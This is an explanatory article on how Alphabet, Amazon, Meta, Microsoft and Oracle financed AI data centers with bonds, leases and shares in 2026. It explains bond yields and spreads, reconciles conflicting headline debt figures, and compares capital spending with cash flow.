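# Big Tech's debt for AI data centers in July 2026

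## The five borrowers and how corporate bonds work

In the week of 6 to 10 July 2026, three events gave bond investors reason to look at how much the largest American technology companies were borrowing to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). On Tuesday, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds and had to offer extra yield on the longest ones to find buyers, according to Gerut's *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). On Thursday, the credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB-, one step above what investors call junk, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). On Friday, Bloomberg published a count of the debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The five companies had doubled their debt over five years, adding about $350 billion, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles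 Down on AI Infrastructure*.

### What the companies sell, and when the money comes in

All five were large and profitable before the AI boom. Amazon runs an online shop and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $142 billion a year at the end of 2025. Microsoft sells Windows and Office and rents out computing power through Azure. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, sells advertising beside search results and YouTube videos and also has a cloud business. Oracle sells database software to companies and governments and has lately begun supplying AI developers. In September 2025 it disclosed a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech is taking on more debt than ever* (2026). Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and makes its money from advertising.

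Financial writers call the group hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing power. Meta fits the term loosely because it has built its data centers mainly for its own services, but tallies of hyperscaler debt generally include it.

Once a company has written a program, the millionth copy costs almost nothing, so software businesses could grow for years without much borrowing. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) quotes the rating agency Moody's, which describes these businesses as changing from "asset-light" to "asset-heavy" companies. An AI data center is a heavy asset because it needs land, a power supply, a building, cooling equipment and many thousands of chips, and the owner pays for nearly all of it before a customer can use any of it.

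Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in the company's April 2026 letter to shareholders that AWS typically pays for data center components 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. The buildings last 30 years or more, while the chips, servers and networking gear last five or six. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and Jassy expected much of the AWS part to start earning money only in 2027 and 2028.

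A delay of at most two years between spending and income can lead a company to borrow billions when its spending is growing quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $10 billion on a site that will bring in $3 billion a year after running costs, starting two years later, and that each year it builds a site twice as large as the last. By the end of the second year it has spent $30 billion and collected nothing. In the third year it collects $3 billion and spends $40 billion. Even if every site turns out to be a good investment, the company will be short of cash for as long as it keeps doubling its spending.

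This is essentially Jassy's argument, and it seems right about the timing. But it depends on as many customers turning up as expected, and Jassy has an interest in saying they will. In the letter, he cites customer commitments as evidence, including one of more than $100 billion from OpenAI, a young company with large bills of its own.

A company in this position can spend its savings, sell new shares or borrow. Power plants, gas fields and offshore wind farms also cost a lot up front and then bring in income for many years, and their owners have long paid for them with bonds.

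### A $1,000 bond

A corporate bond is a loan that a company takes from many lenders at once, split into pieces that the lenders can sell to one another. The company promises to pay fixed interest and return the original sum on a set date. Bondholders own no part of the company, so they get nothing extra if AI makes the company much more profitable. But the company has to pay them even in a bad year, and if it goes bankrupt, they are repaid before shareholders.

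*What Are Corporate Bonds?*, published by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a bond with a face value of $1,000, the sum the company will repay. Its maturity, the time until repayment, is ten years. Its coupon, the fixed yearly interest, is 4%, or $40, usually paid as $20 every six months. These terms stay fixed, but the bond's price changes because the first buyer can sell it the next day for whatever someone else will pay.

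| Price paid | Coupons over ten years | Repayment | Gain | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 | $400 | 4.00% |
| $900 | $400 | $1,000 | $500 | 5.31% |
| $1,100 | $400 | $1,000 | $300 | 2.84% |

The yield is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and keeps the bond to the end. (Its full name is yield to maturity.) Someone who pays $900 gets the same $40 a year as everyone else on a smaller outlay, plus a $100 gain at the end, so the yield is above the coupon. Someone who pays $1,100 loses $100 at the end. More exactly, the yield is the rate *y* that makes the payments, each discounted for the time until it arrives, add up to the price:

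price = 20/(1 + *y*/2) + 20/(1 + *y*/2)² + … + 20/(1 + *y*/2)²⁰ + 1,000/(1 + *y*/2)²⁰

Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions because the payments in the numerator are fixed, so a higher *y* in the denominator means a lower price.

Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise because buyers can get a higher coupon on new ones. Suppose a year of heavy borrowing has pushed up rates, and similar companies now have to offer 5% on new ten-year bonds. Nobody will pay $1,000 for an old bond with a 4% coupon when the same money buys a 5% one. The old bond's price has to fall until it also yields 5%, which means about $922 if it has ten years left. With thirty years left, the price would be about $845, because the buyer is stuck with the low coupon for three times as long. The hyperscalers' lenders are exposed to these larger losses because much of the debt these companies have sold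 is very long-term. Amazon's July bonds ran from three to 40 years, so the longest will still be paying interest after the chips of 2026 and several generations of replacements have worn out.

When the price of an Amazon bond falls, the holder bears the loss, and Amazon keeps paying the same coupon. The lower price affects Amazon when it next sells bonds, because buyers compare the new coupon with the yield on the old bonds.

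### Spreads and basis points

Part of the yield on any company's bonds reflects the general level of interest rates. The usual measure of that level is the yield on US government bonds, called Treasuries, because lenders see very little risk that the government will fail to pay. The extra yield a company pays over a Treasury of similar maturity is its spread. The spread compensates lenders mainly for the risk that the company defaults, and also for the chance that the bond will be harder to sell than a Treasury.

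Spreads are small, so traders quote them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026) reports that Amazon's July bond maturing in 2066 yielded about 1.25 percentage points more than Treasuries. That is a spread of 125 basis points, or $12.50 a year on each $1,000. Spreads are smaller on shorter bonds. For bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in 2026, Murugaboopathy (2026), reporting for Reuters, found a median spread of 40 basis points at two to four years, 60 at five to seven years and 118 beyond twenty years. People in this market argue over small differences because one basis point on $25 billion of bonds comes to $2.5 million a year.

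A bond's yield can rise without its spread widening. If Treasury yields and Amazon's yields both rise by half a percentage point, Amazon pays more to borrow, but lenders have not changed their minds about the company. A wider spread is the better sign that lenders doubt the borrower or are reluctant to hold more of its debt.

### Investment grade, and who lends

Lenders rely on rating agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to estimate how likely a company is to default. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the steps between. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and those rated lower are called high-yield or junk. Quartz (2026) reported in May 2026 that four of the five companies had ratings between AAA (Microsoft) and AA-, while Oracle was well below them at BBB, before the July cut.

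The line matters more than the other steps on the scale because many funds and insurers have rules that keep them from buying bonds rated below it. A company that slips from AA to AA- pays a little more interest, but one that falls below BBB- loses these lenders, and some that already hold its bonds may have to sell.

Life insurers and company pension funds are the traditional buyers of the longest bonds, as Gerut (2026) explains in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’*. They owe people money decades from now and like to own assets that will pay them then. Kevin SigRist, who runs investments for North Carolina's $143 billion public pension system, told Gerut that yields near 5% were attractive, but that the system held less hyperscaler debt than its benchmark because the spreads were so thin. His complaint was about the price of the debt, and he praised the companies' balance sheets in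 the same conversation.

Bond funds are the other big group, and many of them track an index. An index fund holds bonds roughly in proportion to how much each company has outstanding, so when Meta borrows more, the fund buys more Meta bonds. Baynes (2026), a strategist at the fund manager Vanguard, points out that savers who own a broad bond fund are gradually lending more to the AI buildout, often while owning the same companies' shares. If AI disappoints, the bonds and the shares could fall together. Baynes describes most of these borrowers as exceptionally strong and treats the overlap as a diversification issue.

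### Debt outstanding and bonds sold

The July headlines put two kinds of number side by side. One is a stock: what the companies owe on a given day. The other is a flow: what they borrowed over a given stretch of time. The two are connected in a simple way:

debt at the end of the year = debt at the start + new borrowing − repayments

If a company sells $20 billion of bonds and uses the money to pay off $20 billion of old ones, it owes no more than before. Amazon listed debt repayment among the possible uses of the money it raised in July.

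| Figure | What it measures | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $420 billion | Debt on the five balance sheets, as reported in March 2026 | Stock | Gerut |
| About $350 billion | Debt the five added over five years | Change in a stock | Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |
| Over $360 billion | Hyperscalers' US-dollar debt, July 2026 | Stock | Sage Advisory, in Murugaboopathy |
| About $194 billion | Bonds sold from January to 7 July 2026 | Flow | Murugaboopathy |
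| About $132 billion | US bonds sold from January to 31 July 2026 | Flow | Baynes |

The second and third figures are close only by coincidence. The last two differ by $62 billion, and the smaller one has the later closing date. The reason seems to be that the smaller figure counts only dollar bonds, while the larger counts all currencies. Aviva Investors (2026) listed hyperscaler bond sales up to 26 June by company and currency. Dollar sales came to $107 billion, and sales in all currencies to roughly $170 billion. Adding Amazon's $25 billion from July gives $132 billion and about $195 billion, almost exactly the two published figures. Aviva's list also shows that Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026, so only four of the "five borrowers" in the headlines had issued bonds that year.

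The five paid about $10 billion in interest in 2025, according to *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* (Dina, 2026). That is under 2.5% of their roughly $420 billion of debt. The true average rate was probably somewhat higher, because much of the debt was issued late in the year and had not yet accrued a full year's interest, but it was still well below the roughly 5% that SigRist saw on offer. Today's interest payments are mostly on older debt, issued with low coupons when rates were low. The newer debt costs more, and its full annual interest has yet to appear in a year's accounts.

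### How little they used to borrow

Most news stories use Bank of America's estimate that the five companies issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (Tracy, 2026, for Reuters). Vanguard counts a smaller increase, from about $35 billion a year to $93 billion. Most of the gap between the two 2025 figures probably comes from one deal. Edwards (2025), in *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt*, notes that the bank's total included $27 billion for a single Meta data center in Louisiana, without which it drops to $94 billion. Reuters' own figure for 2025, about $108 billion, falls between the bank's and Vanguard's. Depending on the count, borrowing in 2025 was between two and a half and a little over four times the earlier annual average.

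The earlier average includes some years with little borrowing. Amazon's bond sale in November 2025 was its first in three years, according to Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026). Technology companies had also borrowed heavily before. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the industry as a whole, a much wider group than these five, issued more in 2021 than in 2025 after adjusting for inflation. Interest rates were far lower in 2021.

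Vanguard charted the five companies' share of all new US investment-grade bonds, perhaps the fairest way to compare years. The share fell from about 6% in 2022 to around 2% in 2023 and 2024. Borrowing in 2025 only returned it to about 6%, though that borrowing seemed startling at the time. In 2026, the share was about 11% through the end of July.

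## What the $350 billion figure counts

The best-known number from the July reports, $350 billion, could be either the five companies' total debt or the debt they added over five years. Bloomberg's headline, which the news aggregator Byoviral Pulse's *Big Tech Doubles Debt Load to $350 Billion in AI Spending Spree* (2026) repeats, gives it as the total after the debt doubled. The text of Bloomberg's article seems to have meant the added debt, since Sina's *AI投资狂潮之下 科技巨头债务规模翻倍* (2026), a Chinese-language version of it, gives about $350 billion as new debt. Dina uses both meanings in one article: the debt doubles "to $350bn" under the headline, and a few lines later the companies have "piled on about $350bn".

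The two versions cannot both be right. When a debt doubles, the amount added equals the starting amount, so they imply very different totals.

| Version | Five years ago | Added | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled to $350 billion | $175 billion | $175 billion | $350 billion |
| Doubled by adding $350 billion | $350 billion | $350 billion | $700 billion |

### What the companies' accounts show

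Listed companies in the US report their debts every quarter, so anyone can check them. The table below counts bonds, loans and other borrowings, in billions of dollars. It leaves out leases, which the companies list separately.

| Company | 2021 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 14.8 | 10.9 | 80.3 |
| Amazon | at most 51.5 | about 59 | 122.6 |
| Meta | 0 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
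| Microsoft | about 58 | about 43 | about 43 |
| Oracle | 84.2 | 92.6 | 129.5 |
| Total | about 209 | about 234 | about 434 |

The latest figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are for 31 March 2026 and come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Meta's equivalent report. Oracle's financial year ends in May, and its latest figure comes from *Oracle, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors. The older figures come from Oracle's balance sheets and two data sites, ProfitBridge (*Alphabet Long Term Debt 2012-2026*) and OpenCapital (*Long-Term Debt*). OpenCapital's series for Meta begins only in the fourth quarter of 2021.

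The Amazon and Microsoft rows are rougher than the rest. Amazon's 2021 figure is the original size of all the bonds it sold from 2014 to 2021 that still appear in its accounts, and it may have repaid some of them by then. Its 2025 figure is the 2026 figure minus a year of new borrowing, plus a year of repayments. Microsoft's last entry repeats its balance from June 2025. Microsoft sold no bonds in the first half of 2026, so the true number is more likely to be a little lower than higher.

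On these numbers, the five companies' debt cannot total only $350 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle alone owed $332 billion in the spring, which would leave $18 billion for Meta and Microsoft, and Meta owed more than three times that. The headline figure would have been close six months earlier, around the end of 2025, when the five companies owed roughly $330 billion. Amazon then added $54 billion in a single quarter, and Alphabet added $31 billion.

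But an increase of $350 billion doesn't fit the table either. The five companies doubled their bonds and loans by adding about $225 billion, so Bloomberg must have counted something else too, probably leases.

### Why leases probably fill the gap

A company that signs a 15-year lease on a data center commits to paying rent for that time, much as it commits to paying interest when it issues a bond. Accountants therefore record what the future rent is worth today as a liability. In March 2026, for example, Alphabet owed $18.8 billion in future payments on its operating leases (ordinary rentals). After subtracting $2.6 billion for interest, it recorded $16.2 billion on its balance sheet. It had another $2.2 billion of finance leases, which are closer to buying an asset in instalments.

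The companies report lease liabilities separately from debt, while many data providers and credit analysts count them as debt. Amazon had $90.8 billion of long-term lease liabilities, three-quarters as much as its bonds and loans, so the choice greatly affects its total. Meta had $28.0 billion of operating leases, and Oracle had at least $16.3 billion, according to a balance sheet it published partway through its last financial year.

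With Alphabet's $18.4 billion, that makes about $154 billion, which raises the total from $434 billion to nearly $590 billion. This total still excludes Microsoft's leases and the lease payments that Amazon and Oracle owe within a year. Those items would have to add about $110 billion for the total to reach $700 billion. That is a lot, but it is believable because Microsoft runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and rents much of its capacity.

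The July articles' figure for Oracle is another clue to what they count as debt. Techstrong.it, like Dina and Sina, puts Oracle's debt at about 2.5 times its 2025 sales. That ratio must include more than bonds and loans, which were only 1.6 times Oracle's sales in the year to May 2025 and 1.9 times in the year to May 2026.

With leases included, the companies added about $350 billion in debt, and their total was probably near $700 billion. Without leases, they added about $225 billion and owed about $434 billion. Debt doubled by either definition, which may be why the error in the headline was easy to miss.

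The articles also disagree about when the five years began. Most count back from July 2026, but Techstrong.it dates the increase from 2019, apparently confusing two comparisons. Business Report's *Tech giants are piling on debt to fund AI expansion* and Sina's version both use 2019 as the base year for a separate comparison of interest costs. Starting in 2019 would add up to $39 billion to the increase from Alphabet and Amazon alone, all of it from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Alphabet's long-term debt grew from $4.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $14.8 billion two years later, and Amazon sold $28.5 billion of bonds in 2020 and 2021.

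### Dollar bonds, and Amazon on its own

The investment firm Sage Advisory counted only dollar-denominated debt in its July estimate of over $360 billion. Murugaboopathy reported that, by the firm's estimate, this debt had more than doubled in the ten months since September 2025.

Counting only dollar debt excludes about $26 billion of Alphabet's $80.3 billion, which was in euros, sterling and Swiss francs, and $16.8 billion that Amazon owed in euros. If all of Oracle's debt is treated as dollar debt, the four companies other than Microsoft had roughly $347 billion of it in the spring. Meta's total then rose to $83.7 billion by the end of June, according to Meta (2026), and Amazon sold its $25 billion of bonds in July. That makes nearly $400 billion, so Sage's "over $360 billion" is the right size and perhaps a bit low. It may leave out bank loans or bonds close to maturity.

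The speed of the doubling is believable too. If dollar debt more than doubled to $360 billion, the companies would have added at least $180 billion. They sold about $132 billion of dollar bonds from January to July 2026. Meta's $30 billion increase in late 2025 and Amazon's $15 billion sale that November bring the total to $177 billion, without counting anything Alphabet or Oracle sold that autumn.

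Counts of a single company's debt also vary. The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* (2026) puts Amazon's debt after the July sale at $140.7 billion, up $90.5 billion in a year. Amazon's accounts list $121.8 billion of bonds in March, and adding the $25 billion from the July sale gives $146.8 billion. Repayments could explain part of the $6 billion difference, since $2.8 billion of Amazon's debt was due within a year. By either count, Amazon alone owed about as much in July 2026 as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owed in 2021.

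The debt total also depends on whether it counts the amount the companies must repay or the current market value of their bonds. Amazon's $121.8 billion of bonds had a market value of $113.6 billion in March because many of them were issued in earlier years at low interest rates.

| What is counted | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's bonds | about $141 billion | After the July 2026 sale |
| Dollar debt of the hyperscalers | over $360 billion | July 2026 |
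| Bonds and loans of the five, all currencies | about $434 billion | Spring 2026 |
| The same, plus leases on the balance sheet | probably near $700 billion | Implied by Bloomberg's count |

*Concerns grow over AI giants' hidden debts* (Chivers, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, $1.65 trillion for the same five companies, which includes much more than the debt they report.

### How much of the increase was for AI

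Most headlines treated the whole increase as AI debt. The companies' own documents are little help in checking this. Amazon raised almost $54 billion in March 2026 for "general corporate purposes", and used the same phrase in July. It was slightly more specific about its November 2025 bond sale, whose uses included investments, capital expenditure and repaying earlier debt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Oracle's wording also allows for acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks.

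A more detailed label wouldn't do much to clarify what the debt paid for, because money from bonds goes into the same account as money from customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's business brought in $45.8 billion and it spent $35.7 billion on property and equipment, so it could pay for all its data centers from its own cash and have $10 billion left. In the same quarter, it borrowed about $30 billion, after repayments, and bought Wiz, a cybersecurity company, for $29.5 billion, so the bonds could be counted as paying for Wiz.

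In the same quarter a year earlier, though, Alphabet spent only $17.2 billion on property and equipment. If it had kept to that, it would have had $28.6 billion left over in early 2026, nearly enough to buy Wiz without borrowing. It also spent $15.1 billion on share buybacks in the earlier quarter and nothing on them in 2026. Without the AI buildout, Alphabet would probably have borrowed much less.

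In the same quarter, Amazon brought in nearly $53 billion from borrowing, after repayments. About $17 billion of that covered the gap between its capital spending and the cash its business generated. Another $15 billion went on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, and about $20 billion was still in cash and securities at the end of March. Some of those stakes may be indirect AI spending, since Amazon is a large investor in the AI developer Anthropic. The cash may well go into data centers later, but on 31 March it was too early to count the whole sum as AI spending.

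The timing of the borrowing is better evidence than the labels. The five companies' bonds and loans grew by only about $25 billion between 2021 and the spring of 2025, then nearly doubled over the next year, growing by about $200 billion. "Doubled over five years" therefore makes the growth sound steadier than it was.

Much of the older debt has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft borrowed heavily to buy LinkedIn in 2016 and has since been paying down its debt. Oracle already owed $84.2 billion in 2021, after years of acquisitions and share buybacks. Its debt rose by about $15 billion in the year to May 2023, when it bought the medical records company Cerner. It barely changed over the next two years, then rose by $37 billion in the year to May 2026. Oracle's capital spending that year was $55.7 billion, up from $21.2 billion the year before, mainly because it was expanding its data centers.

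The $200 billion from the latest year is therefore a reasonable upper limit for AI's share of the $225 billion increase in bonds and loans. The real share is lower if Wiz and the unspent cash don't count, but probably still well over half. Alphabet told investors in 2026 that the overwhelming majority of its planned spending would go to technical infrastructure, paid for with cash from its business, new debt and new shares.

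The same estimate can't simply be scaled up to Bloomberg's $350 billion. If that figure includes leases, it includes Amazon's leases on warehouses and delivery stations as well as data centers, and Amazon would have needed many of those buildings even without AI.

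## Why capital spending has outrun the companies' cash

Four of the five companies have long earned far more cash than they needed, which makes their borrowing look odd. Oracle is the exception.

A company's operating cash flow is what its business brings in after paying wages, suppliers, interest and taxes. Subtracting capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on buildings, chips and other equipment, gives its free cash flow. Dividends and share buybacks then come out of free cash flow:

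operating cash flow − capex − dividends − buybacks = cash left over, or a gap to fill

Savings, new debt or new shares have to fill any gap, and acquisitions widen it, as Wiz did for Alphabet.

In 2025, Meta had $115.8 billion of operating cash flow and $72.2 billion of capital spending, so its free cash flow was about $43.6 billion. It paid $5.3 billion in dividends and spent $26.3 billion on buybacks, which left $12 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, its operating cash flow was $31.9 billion and its capital spending was $31.1 billion, which left it about $570 million short of covering its $1.35 billion dividend.

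### Amazon's cash since 2024

Amazon reports its cash flow as a running 12-month total, which smooths out the holiday shopping season. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and capex is the difference between the other two columns.

| 12 months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
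| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

In the results for March 2026, Amazon reported 30% more operating cash flow than a year earlier, but its free cash flow fell almost to zero because capex had risen by $59.3 billion. Over the whole table, operating cash flow grew by 45% while capex nearly tripled.

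The last row shows a sharp drop. Each row covers 12 months, so the difference between the last two rows is the change from the September quarter of 2025 to the September quarter of 2026. Between those quarters, Amazon's capex rose by about $41.7 billion, while its operating cash flow rose by only $6.9 billion. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call, reports capex of $75.9 billion for the quarter.

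According to Gerut, Jassy told analysts in April that the faster AWS grows, the more Amazon has to spend in the short term, because it pays for data centers before it earns from them. The October results give this some support. Amazon reported that AWS sales grew 39%, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and that the unit's quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

But if growth causes the shortfall, the shortfall will probably last at least another year, based on Amazon's forecasts. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

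### When Alphabet and Meta turned negative

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and negative $9.1 billion in the September quarter, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). If *Alphabet (NASDAQ: GOOGL) Posts Negative Free Cash Flow* (Scott, 2026) is right, the June figure was the first negative one since the company went public in 2004.

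Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the September quarter. Profit and cash differ because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company buys $10 billion of servers that should last five years, its cash falls by $10 billion immediately, but its profit falls by only about $2 billion a year. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against profit.

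Part of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary. Its operating cash flow fell by 13% even though its operating profit rose by 30%, because $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and inventory. Inventory had grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the start of the year. Alphabet has not explained why, but it has begun selling its own AI chips as complete systems, which requires holding stock. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, it would have had about $8 billion of free cash flow.

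Alphabet's next quarter looks harder. The company has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for 2026. If its business brings in $42 billion in cash again, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short.

Alphabet almost certainly generated $64 billion of free cash flow over the 12 months to March 2026, although some reports attribute that amount to a single quarter of 2026. A single quarter is impossible, because Alphabet's entire operating cash flow was $45.8 billion in the March quarter and lower in the next two. Free cash flow for the last three quarters of the 12-month period adds up to about $59 billion, so the first quarter would need to add only another $5 billion.

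Meta's free cash flow turned negative one quarter after Alphabet's. It fell from $10.6 billion in the September quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the June quarter of 2026 and negative $2.1 billion in the next quarter, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Capex rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion over the year. Meta had also agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over the next decade to settle claims about young people's safety, and an early payment could account for much of the $2.1 billion shortfall.

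Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the September quarter, and its business had brought in almost $183 billion in the year to June, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). However, free cash flow makes Microsoft's finances look somewhat better than they are, because the company relies more than the others on finance leases (FactSet, 2026). These leases let Microsoft use equipment without paying the full price at the start. Microsoft counts them in its headline capex, but they don't reduce free cash flow when it signs them.

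That advantage may be shrinking. Microsoft's cash payments for property grew faster than its total capital spending in the September quarter, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

### The plans for 2026

FactSet puts the five companies' capex at $95 billion in their 2020 financial years. By 2025 it was about $400 billion, according to Aviva Investors. Most of the companies then raised their 2026 plans during the year, in billions of dollars:

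| Company | Earlier plan for 2026 | Plan at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 175 | about 170 |

Amazon raised its spending plan in July and kept to it in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's lower figure comes from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). The four companies' latest plans total $730 billion, using the midpoint of each range. Oracle spent another $55.7 billion in its last financial year, so the five together are heading for roughly $785 billion, about eight times the 2020 figure.

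Other published totals for 2026 differ mainly in what they include. The widely quoted $828 billion uses the top of each company's guidance range, includes as much as $88 billion for Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns an AI developer, and leaves out Oracle. FactSet's July estimate was only a little over $690 billion because it counted only cash payments and used each company's financial year. FactSet found that company guidance came close to $800 billion when measured by calendar year with finance leases and customer prepayments included.

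FactSet attributes part of the increase in capital spending to higher prices for components, especially memory chips. Companies would have had to spend more even to buy the same number of servers.

### How much of it the companies can pay for themselves

In July, Goldman Sachs forecast that the five companies would have about $750 billion of capital spending and about $778 billion of operating cash flow in 2026. It also expected them to issue debt equal to about a third of their capital spending, or roughly $250 billion, according to Murugaboopathy. Under that forecast, operating cash flow would cover all of their capital spending and leave about $28 billion, so most of the borrowed money would have to be used for something else.

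The companies also need cash for things that don't count as capital spending. They pay dividends, make acquisitions and repay old bonds when they come due. Aviva Investors estimates that Amazon and Alphabet have committed more than $120 billion to investments in AI developers, although about $85 billion of that depends on future milestones.

Goldman's $778 billion cash forecast also now looks too high. Over the latest 12 months each has reported, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together had about $531 billion of operating cash flow. Meta has been generating around $33 billion a quarter, or a little over $130 billion a year. Oracle would have to supply well over $100 billion to make up the difference, and its total sales in the year to May were only about $68 billion. The holiday quarter will raise the total, and Goldman may define cash flow differently. But capex is heading for $785 billion,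 so the five companies will probably spend more on it in 2026 than they generate in operating cash flow.

The shift toward debt is recent. According to FactSet, the yearly increase in the companies' debt equaled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. FactSet puts the five companies' total debt at about $700 billion, which is consistent with the broader measure of debt that includes leases.

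### Why a company with savings borrows

Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, slightly more than its $83.7 billion of long-term debt. By July, Amazon had sold $92 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice its cash shortfall for the 12 months to September.

Companies keep savings partly because large bills can arrive without warning. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. That is more than a quarter of the savings Meta held in June. The company plans to appeal.

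Keeping borrowed money in reserve also costs less than the full interest rate. A company can put the money into Treasuries until it needs it, so its net cost is roughly the spread between its borrowing rate and the Treasury yield. At a spread of 1.25 percentage points, holding $10 billion costs about $125 million a year, a modest price if the company expects borrowing to become harder. FactSet describes the hyperscalers as racing to raise money before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and compete for the same investors.

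Debt also tends to be cheaper than new shares. Suppose a hypothetical company worth $2 trillion makes $100 billion a year in profit and needs to raise $10 billion. If it sells bonds at 5%, it pays $500 million a year in interest. US companies can generally deduct interest from taxable profit, so at the 21% federal rate the after-tax cost is $395 million. If it sells shares instead, the new shareholders own about 0.5% of the company, and their part of the profit starts at about $500 million a year. If AI triples the company's profit, their part grows to about $1.5 billion a year, while bondholders would still get $500 million.

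Managers who are more confident about AI have more reason to prefer bonds to selling shares. Jassy expects AWS to bring in more than $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, and if he believes that, he has little reason to sell part of that future income now. If the plan fails, bonds become the more expensive choice because the interest is fixed.

Economists would say that some of the saving from borrowing is an illusion. In 1958, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in a simple model without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a company gains nothing by borrowing instead of selling shares. Debt is cheaper, but it makes the existing shares riskier, and the added risk cancels the gain. The tax deduction for interest is a real saving, and for companies with little debt it is probably most of the advantage.

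Companies also like to pay for long-lived assets with long-term debt, so that each year's customers help pay for the building they use. This works for a data center's land, walls and power supply, but much less well for chips, because a company that buys servers with a 40-year bond has to pay for their replacements long before it repays the bond. FactSet expects computing equipment to make up about 60% of data center spending in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, and about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets.

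### Selling shares instead

For years these companies mostly bought back their own shares. In June 2026, Alphabet instead announced a plan to raise $80 billion by selling new shares, and a day later it increased the amount to $84.75 billion. FactSet calls it the largest share sale ever by a listed company.

About $44.75 billion of the money Alphabet set out to raise was for general purposes such as AI spending, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is an at-the-market program, which lets Alphabet sell new shares gradually at the going price, so it did not receive all the money in June. The program's main purpose is to cover the taxes due when employees receive shares as part of their pay. This keeps cash free for investment, so it helps pay for data centers indirectly.

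In the September quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, according to Rijo, and bought back no stock. The $41.1 billion it raised was more than four times its free cash flow deficit for the quarter.

The unsold shares may also have inflated a reported fundraising total for all five companies. In early June, Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the five had raised $255 billion in debt and equity so far that year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. They had sold only about $170 billion of bonds by late June, so the total seems to include nearly all of Alphabet's $84.75 billion in equity, including shares it had yet to sell.

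Oracle has a stronger reason to sell shares, because it could lose its investment-grade rating if it borrows more. In the year to May 2026, it raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity. The equity was mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a set dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. For the following year, Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion, split roughly evenly between debt and shares.

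Amazon and Meta have relied mainly on bonds, though Meta said in October that it would create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. Microsoft has not needed a share sale or a large bond sale.

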